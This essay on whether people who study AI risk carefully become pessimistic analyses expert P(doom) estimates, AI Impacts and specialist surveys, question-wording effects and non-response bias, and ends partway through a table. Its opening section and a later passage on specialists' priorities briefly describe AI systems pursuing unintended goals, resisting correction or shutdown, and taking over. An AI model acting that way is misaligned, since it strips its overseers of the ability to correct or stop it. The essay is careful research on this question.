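# Do people who study AI risk carefully conclude that it will go badly? Expert opinion, selection effects and how to weigh them

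## What the claim says and what would make it true

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People who work on the question often estimate the probability of this, informally called their P(doom), and the figures range from practically zero to 99%. One claim about these figures is that people who study AI risk carefully usually conclude that it will go badly.

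The worry is that companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning and programming, and that some of these systems will end up with goals their developers didn't intend. This could happen because developers can reward the behaviour they see but cannot directly inspect the goal behind it. The systems would then pursue those goals, and people would find that they could no longer correct the systems or switch them off. The systems wouldn't need to be malicious, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. Specialists call the resulting tendency towards similar sub-goals instrumental convergence. Optimists reject one or more of these steps. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, published in September 2026 after public warnings from AI company staff,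 gives two of their reasons: people usually notice dangers and fix them as they emerge, and even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

Most of the opinions come from three groups. AI researchers, as the term is used here, publish or work on AI in general, whether or not they have studied its risks. Risk specialists work mainly on AI safety, AI governance or catastrophic risks from AI. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Their record is good partly because they are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

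Expert views on the probability of an AI catastrophe span nearly the whole scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes the probability is effectively zero.

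### Three claims in one sentence

Seth Herd, who works full time on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gave an unusually complete version of the claim in August 2025. He was commenting on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill that cites some fairly low estimates of extinction risk. "The more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are," Herd wrote. He added that people who study the problem seriously arrive at different figures, almost all of them far above 10%, and that their views deserve far more weight than those of forecasters who have spent less time on it. Another commenter, Arepo, replied "Citation needed". Herd conceded that he had no clean citation and doubted that one existed. He based his belief on the many individual opinions and surveys he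 had looked at, and on his impression that optimists seldom address the strongest versions of the arguments for risk.

Herd's comment contains three separate claims:

- The report claim: risk specialists report a high probability of existential catastrophe.
- The cause claim: studying the question makes people more worried.
- The evidence claim: the specialists' worry is good evidence that the risk is high.

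The report claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a thousand students attend a lecture on AI risk. Fifty of them, pessimistic by temperament, already think the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and the other 950 think it is 1%. The lecture changes nobody's mind. The fifty find the subject fascinating and specialize in it, while the rest go into other work. Ten years later, a pollster surveys the specialists, and they all say 30%. The report claim is true, but the cause claim is false because studying AI risk didn't change anyone's estimate. The evidence claim is also false because the 30% came from temperament alone, so the pollster would have found the same number whether the real risk was one in two or one in a million. This is an example of self-selection, in which people enter, stay in or leave a field because of views they already hold.

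A lecture one-sided enough to frighten all thousand students would make the cause claim true but leave the evidence claim false. If the fifty had instead arrived worried because they had already spotted a real flaw in how companies train AI, their opinion would be good evidence, even though the lecture had done nothing to form it.

The three claims therefore need different kinds of support. A survey is enough for the report claim, provided that it defines the catastrophe and a fair share of specialists reply. The cause claim is harder to support, because researchers have to ask the same people before and after they study the question, or give the arguments to randomly chosen people and see whether their views change. Comparing specialists with outsiders at a single moment doesn't show whether the study or the worry came first. Field's academic version of the cause claim has this problem.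 He found that the least worried AI experts in his survey were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of safety research, and he suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. He may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and that would produce the same correlation.

The evidence claim requires a reason to think that specialists would have given lower figures if the risk had been lower. That reason could be a record of calibrated forecasts on similar questions, or independent routes to the same answer.

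Popular versions tend to go directly from the report claim to the evidence claim. *Experts are highly concerned*, an introduction for general readers, asks whether experts have "looked into the technicalities and found the concerns to be legitimate", and answers yes. Its support includes a May 2023 open letter, whose signatories include founders of the leading AI companies, and some remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. These are good evidence that prominent people have expressed concern, but they don't establish how closely each signatory examined the technicalities, or whether doing so changed anyone's mind.

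### What counts as going badly

Someone who says AI "will go badly" could mean at least three things: that catastrophe is more likely than not, that its chance is at least 10%, or that its chance, even if small, is big enough to demand action.

Take a specialist who says 12%. She refutes the claim on the likelier-than-not reading, because she gives 88% to there being no catastrophe. On the one-in-ten reading she supports it. She also supports it on the too-large-to-ignore reading, as almost anyone would who learned that a plane had a one-in-eight chance of crashing. Her opinion is the same throughout, and a writer who wants to count her for either side can do so by choosing the reading. (The number is a realistic one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave 12% in 2025.)

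Herd means the one-in-ten reading. He calls probabilities below 10% not viable for anyone who has looked in detail, but he also says in the same discussion that he isn't declaring humanity doomed, only that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Someone who hears that careful people "conclude that it will go badly" will most likely think they consider a bad outcome more likely than not, which is a much stronger claim than Herd's.

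The too-large-to-ignore reading has the opposite problem, which is that it excludes hardly anyone. MacAskill observes that most people almost never do things that they know carry a 5% chance of killing them. He also estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is above 0.1%, so by MacAskill's estimate it is too large to ignore. If the sceptics count as supporting the claim, we can't learn much from it about how careful study affects people's views.

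As evidence, the open letter of May 2023 has the same weakness. Its single sentence says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person could sign it whether they believed the risk was 1% or 90%.

The one-in-ten reading is therefore the most useful one to test, since informed people disagree about whether it is true. The likelier-than-not reading still needs its own check, because it is what the words ordinarily mean.

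### Why two estimates are seldom comparable

Even with a threshold fixed, the percentages themselves often describe different things. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, shows how far this can go within one person's opinions. In April 2023 he published separate probabilities for several events, counting as "powerful" any AI that makes human labour obsolete:

| Event | Christiano's probability |
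|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including by systems that AI builds later | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano also told a podcast that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The headline of Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the upper figure. Elsewhere he is listed at 50%. All of these are recognisably his views, so someone compiling expert estimates can make him look calm or alarmed by choosing among them. Christiano warned against relying on the exact numbers, saying that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days.

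The largest differences in the table come from the choice of event. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it also includes futures where people survive but have no say in what happens. Writers often cite estimates of the two side by side. MacAskill, for instance, counts permanent disempowerment by AI as failure to survive. He then cites about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters, which cover only extinction, alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for existential risk of every kind. All three figures include other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, so none is a P(doom) for AI.

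Time frames are as easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times article gives the period as "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which is less than half as long. Other estimates run to 2100, and some have no end date.

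Then there are conditions. Many estimates assume that someone builds high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term that the research group AI Impacts uses in its surveys for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the two kinds of estimate are related like this:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(HLMI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given HLMI by then)

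Someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, gives catastrophe an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. She can truthfully report either 20% or 12%. Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a reader who fully agreed with the book could still hope that governments will stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

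Estimates also differ in how much effort they assume people will make to prevent a bad outcome. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build allows for people trying to prevent one. He said his figure would be about 50% if nobody tried, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given one estimate based on his independent impression, above 50%, and another that takes other people's opinions into account, 10–20%. Anyone counting how many experts agree should use the independent figure, because the adjusted one already includes the opinions of others.

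Two other problems can shift survey results even when everyone answers sincerely. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. Participation bias occurs when the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't.

Finally, a group has no single opinion, so someone has to choose a summary. Suppose five specialists put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 80%. The median, the middle value, is 5%. The mean is (1 + 2 + 5 + 30 + 80) ÷ 5 = 23.6%, nearly five times as high. Both describe the group correctly, but only the mean depends on how high the most worried members' estimates are. If the most worried specialist came down from 80% to 40%, the mean would drop to 15.6% and the median would stay at 5%. On the one-in-ten reading, three of the five specialists reject the claim, even though their mean is well above 10%.

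Journalists do confuse the mean and the median. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that experts gave "an average estimate of 5%" for human extinction, citing an AI Impacts survey. The 5% was the median, and the mean was 14.4%. The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.

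## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Many of the most quoted numbers about expert opinion on AI risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, by emailing people who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

Few of the AI researchers surveyed are risk specialists. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey therefore can't settle whether people who study AI risk carefully conclude that it will go badly, though writers often cite it as evidence that they do. It does show what people who know the technology but haven't specialized in its dangers believe, which is the baseline needed to tell whether specialists are unusually worried.

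### The latest wave

AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organizers invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five major AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

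The main risk question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to existential catastrophe as defined earlier. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts gave other respondents one of two variants of the question. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's Czech account, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same mean and median, rounded.

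Almost exactly half of AI researchers agree that AI "will go badly" if the phrase means at least a one-in-ten chance of a bad outcome. Most don't think a bad outcome is more likely than not, since about three quarters put the chance below 25%.

The median estimate of the risk doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but only a small share of answers had to change for this to happen. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them give at least 10%. That share was about 47% across the three versions of the question in 2023, and 51% in 2024. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 14.4% to 18.3%.

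Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they predate everything that happened in AI in 2025 and 2026.

Some small press polls are more recent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. Opinion may have changed since then, but the two polls asked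 different questions, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For a random sample of 50, the number of Nordic experts questioned by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, the margin would be about 14 points. These margins allow only for chance in who is sampled, and not for any difference between people who reply to a newspaper and people who don't.

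Even a large poll about slowing AI development wouldn't test the claim, because a preference about pace is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. The same is true of a signature on the open letter of May 2023.

### What the earlier waves add

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 waves in far more detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The article appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its newest data are from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted, took part.

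Everyone in that wave was asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

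Many researchers were both optimistic and worried. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. It is therefore accurate to report both that 68% of AI researchers are optimistic and that 58% see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

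The series also doesn't show a steady rise in alarm. On the HLMI question, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk in that period. In a separate 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the conferences about the same five outcomes. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues.

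Other opinions changed more. The median probability respondents gave to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. In the 2016 survey, respondents as a group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

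In 2023 AI Impacts also showed some respondents a short version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what its developers ask for, which may not be what they want. This is one of the main arguments for AI risk, and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Of those who got a different question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research, though they may have been thinking of the general public. Still, most AI researchers evidently don't believe that the people who worry about AI understand it best.

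### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so that differences between the groups' answers show how much the wording matters. These were the four questions about extinction-level outcomes in 2023:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, assuming HLMI | 5% | 38% |
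| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

The bottom row is odd because the group that estimated the probability of extinction from humans losing control of AI gave higher numbers than the group that estimated extinction from AI advances of any kind. The first event can't be more probable, because it is included in the second. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance, although the narrower question also had the higher median in 2022. A likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control gives people a specific story to imagine, and an event often seems more probable when we can picture how it would happen.

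Question wording changes researchers' forecast dates much more than their risk estimates. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents by what year there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The gap was even larger between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close, but in the 2024 wave they were still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note that respondents had to consider several specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date for all occupations.

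The most extreme framing effect comes from members of the public. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in two different ways, and the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. People gave the far lower estimates when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and required an answer in the form "1 in X".

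If AI researchers were as easily swayed, we could learn almost nothing from a median of 5% or 10%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers of 10% or more, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny number. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that answers in the "1 in X" format are more reliable.

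Grace's reply works well against the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but less well against the possibility that people have no settled estimate and base their answers on the format. They may infer from a percentage scale that 5% is a small number, and from a comparison with lightning that 1 in 300,000 is a normal size for a risk. If so, the lower answers deserve no more trust than the higher ones. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work and know the subject, but only an experiment that gave them both formats could show how much smaller.

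Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the survey's questions themselves. AI Impacts invited him to take part in the 2023 wave, but he declined after reading them. He told *Scientific American*, for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He argues that asking a researcher for the probability of human extinction already presents extinction as a serious possibility.

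The 2023 figures give Dietterich some support, but the difference is modest. When the question was only about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. When extremely bad outcomes were one of five options, alongside extremely good ones, 38% still gave them at least 10%. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

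Grace also concedes that the questions combine extinction with similarly bad outcomes, and nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers tend to be more concerned about those than about extinction. A headline that reports a median of 10% as "a 10% chance of human extinction" therefore probably overstates what the researchers meant.

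### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a group at University College London, tried to avoid these problems by not asking for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The group sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

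This result is compatible with a survey in which half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, because the two surveys measure different things. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and who is nearly certain that deepfakes will damage the next election in her country. If asked what worries her most, she may well say deepfakes, because they are close and she sees new ones every week. The London group would then correctly count her among the 97% who didn't name existential risk, and AI Impacts would correctly count her among the 51% who gave at least 10%.

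Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might name it as his greatest worry because so much is at stake. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of how many researchers think the risk is high, or even a lower limit on that number.

Answers in the AI Impacts survey also fit this explanation. In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. The figures were 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals. So these researchers, like the London respondents, ranked misinformation well above extinction or disempowerment as a concern, even though they gave the latter a median probability of 10%.

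The way the London group sorted answers may have lowered the 3% slightly. Its separate category for alignment and control, which held 4.0% of answers, could include some from people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. Even if no answer was in both categories, the total would be about 7%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data support a weaker claim, that existential risk isn't most AI researchers' first worry. Respondents could name only one worry, so their answers don't show what they think about the possibilities they left out. The survey has better evidence that researchers are positive about AI on the whole. 87% said that the benefits outweigh the risks or balance them, and only 9% said that the risks are greater. This agrees with the AI Impacts survey, in which 68% thought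 good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and with a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the London group summarizes. The largest group in that survey, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

The London group also criticizes AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. But the AI Impacts results do show the divisions, with answers ranging from 0% to very high numbers. The point about privileged knowledge is stronger, because publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't qualify anyone to forecast the fate of humanity. AI Impacts largely accepts this. Grace says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that one reason to collect them is to check the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.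 Researchers can help check that assumption by reporting their opinions honestly, even if they are poor forecasters.

### Who answers and who doesn't

In all these surveys, most of the people invited never reply. If worried researchers are more willing than others to spend 15 minutes on questions about the future of AI, the results will exaggerate how worried researchers are overall.

The effect can be large. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If researchers with this view were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be only about 17%. For example, if 170 of 1,000 researchers held the view, and 30% of them replied but only 10% of the other 830 did, AI Impacts would receive 51 replies from the first group and 83 from the second. The first group would then make up 38% of the 134 replies.

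More generally, if *s* is the share of worried people among those who answer, and worried people are *k* times as likely to answer, then:

true share = *s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

The same formula applies to the 51% from the 2024 wave:

| How much likelier worried people are to answer | True share if 38% observed (2023) | True share if 51% observed (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 38% | 51% |
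| 1.5 times | 29% | 41% |
| 2 times | 23% | 34% |
| 3 times | 17% | 26% |

A threefold difference would thus turn an even split into a clear majority below 10%, but about a quarter of AI researchers would still be at 10% or more. This kind of bias would have to be even stronger to make serious worry a fringe opinion.

People can only avoid a survey because of its subject if they know what the subject is. AI Impacts' invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and everyone who took part was paid $50. Some people could still guess. The emails named members of the team and linked to earlier waves, and a handful of researchers wrote in to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. In 2022, while trying to raise the response rate, AI Impacts sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine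 Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its pessimism about AI. Response rates didn't differ systematically, so the names on the invitation probably had little influence, although Grace says that this wasn't a careful experiment.

We can calculate the largest effect that some kinds of bias could have. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Suppose they all left for Dietterich's reason, and none would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. Adding them to the 2,778 respondents would lower the share who did from 38% to 32%. People who left partway through would change the result even less, since 95% of respondents finished.

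A similar calculation shows how much enthusiasts could have raised the result. If all of the 10.3% of respondents who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines gave at least 10%, excluding them would have lowered the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 31%. Grace adds that the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little.

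None of this covers the largest group, which is the people who never opened the survey. To learn something about them, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and looked up public information about their gender, region, career stage, number of citations and type of employer. There were real differences:

- People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
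- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers overall.
- Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant connection with answers about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their low response rate may have raised the risk figures slightly. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the shortage of such respondents probably lowered the risk figures.

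The comparison makes it unlikely that a shortage of senior respondents, for example, badly skewed the results, but it can't rule out bias from opinion itself. Two researchers of the same age, at the same university and with the same number of citations, can disagree completely about AI risk. If only the worried one answers, a comparison of their public records won't reveal the bias. AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 people replied, and two of them said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to measure how common this is, but their replies show that some researchers decline because of their opinions.

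The London survey is more exposed to this problem. The group did not pay respondents, and its response rate was lower. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the responses that the group analysed. By that stricter count, the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey had a rate of 8%. The 3% who named existential risk in the London survey would be too high if worried people were more eager to answer there too, or too low if researchers tired of talk about extinction were more eager.

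Grace suggests a more direct test, in which AI Impacts would offer some randomly chosen invitees much more than $50 so that people with little interest in the subject also reply. If the better-paid group gave clearly lower probabilities, it would mean the existing surveys exaggerate how worried AI researchers are.

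## Surveys of risk specialists, and whether thought goes with worry

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Fifty-nine of them let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

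These specialists clearly support the report claim if it means that the chance of catastrophe is at least one in ten, since about three quarters of them gave 14% or more. Most of them don't support it if it means that catastrophe is more likely than not. Half gave 25% or less, and no more than about a quarter gave more than 50%, although nine of the 59 gave at least 70%.

The question covered every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the 25% isn't an estimate of the risk from AI alone. This probably doesn't change the conclusion about the one-in-ten reading. If each attendee attributed at least 72% of the risk to AI, everyone who answered 14% or more would still put the risk from AI alone at 10% or more. But one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses,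 so the share due to AI must vary.

Attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" covers. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore includes some futures that the people who gave the estimates wouldn't call catastrophes.

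Some of the worry was about dangers other than AI systems escaping human control. The organizers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, mainly because of attendees who expect human-level AI after 2032. Someone can want less effort there and still think misaligned AI very dangerous, but these answers are a reason not to assume the 25% reflects one particular view of how AI goes wrong.

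### Which specialists answer makes a large difference

The organizers warned that their sample leans towards people who already thought these risks deserve attention. Critics added that most of those invited came from one part of the field, close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. This could push the median either way. Researchers who expect human-level AI to be far off have little reason to attend such a meeting, and their absence raises the median. But one critic listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaigners for a pause in AI development among the groups outside that circle, and including more of them would have raised the median even higher.

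An older survey shows how much the choice of specialists can matter. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who researched the long-term effects of AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%, but the figures depended heavily on where people worked:

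| Affiliation given | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| None | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| Any other | 22 | 26% | 28% |

The five people who said they worked at MIRI contributed almost a quarter of the overall mean. Without them, the mean would have been about 35%. The median for OpenAI staff was 26%, far below the MIRI median, though both groups worked full time on advanced AI. If careful study reliably led to one conclusion, the two groups' estimates should have been closer.

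Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar population at about the same time and got much lower estimates than Bensinger did. They looked for people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, which is close to the careful study described in the claim. The 75 respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The survey's definition included catastrophes from misuse, which Bensinger's question left out, so one would expect its figures to be higher than his.

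Nobody has fully explained the gap. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only one of 43 in the other. Yet Bensinger's respondents from other organizations still had a median of 26%, as the table shows. The answer format may have contributed too. Bensinger let people type any number, whereas Clarke and his colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. Knowing where Bensinger worked may also have made pessimists keener to reply, or made moderates feel a higher answer was expected.

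Bensinger suspected a bias in the other direction, with specialists understating their estimates in public because someone who announces a 70% chance of doom sounds like a crank. One researcher who had taken a survey of this kind remembered feeling odd about giving 65% to events that respected colleagues would put at 10%, but gave their real estimate anyway. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure, so they are probably a better guide to what specialists believe than public statements are.

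All three surveys support the report claim on the one-in-ten reading, since at least half of the specialists in each gave 10% or more to something like an existential catastrophe. The support is weakest in the survey by Clarke and his colleagues, where the median was exactly 10%, the same as among AI researchers in general in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Those two surveys asked different questions several years apart, but specialists as a group may be closer to AI researchers in general than the summit figures suggest.

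### Researchers who had thought more about the risk

Specialists differ from other researchers in many ways besides how much they have thought about AI risk, including their employers, friends and reasons for entering the field. A cleaner test is whether, within a single survey, people who have thought more about the subject are more worried. AI Impacts can run this test because in 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

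On the questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little" about it. Respondents who had thought more were therefore more worried, though their median was still below 10%.

The groups probably differ less than the gap between 9% and 5% suggests, because answers cluster at round numbers, as they did when the overall median doubled between 2023 and 2024. If 45% of a group answer 10% or more, the group's median will probably be 5%. If 49.9% do, the median can be one of the few answers in between, such as 9%. So a difference of about five percentage points in the share answering 10% or more could move the median from 5% to 9%.

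The same article contains a much more dramatic result, which would be strong evidence of a link between thought and worry if it were correct. A table in its appendix gives the share of each group that put more than 10% on extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence:

| Probability above 10% for | Thought little | Thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcomes | 68% | 41% |
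| Extremely bad outcomes | 34% | 71% |

These figures conflict with a second table in the same appendix. According to the figures, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject are twice as likely as the others to see a serious chance of something like extinction. But the second table gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both groups, and if 71% of a group gave more than 10%, that group's median must also be above 10%.

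The row for extremely good outcomes has the same problem. The second table gives medians of 15% for those who had thought more and 10% for those who had thought less. But if only 41% of the first group gave a probability above 10%, its median can't be above 10%, and if 68% of the second group did, its median must be above 10%.

The total for the whole survey is a further check. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 38%, or about 1,028, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That should include 790 of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot (71%) and 211 of the 621 who had thought little (34%), which leaves only 27 of the remaining 970 respondents. It is hard to believe that only 3% of the people in the middle would have given 10% or more, when 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more did.

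One simple mistake would explain all of this. Suppose someone swapped the two figures for the people who had thought a lot, so that 71% belongs to extremely good outcomes and 41% to extremely bad ones. The numbers for extremely bad outcomes would then look like this:

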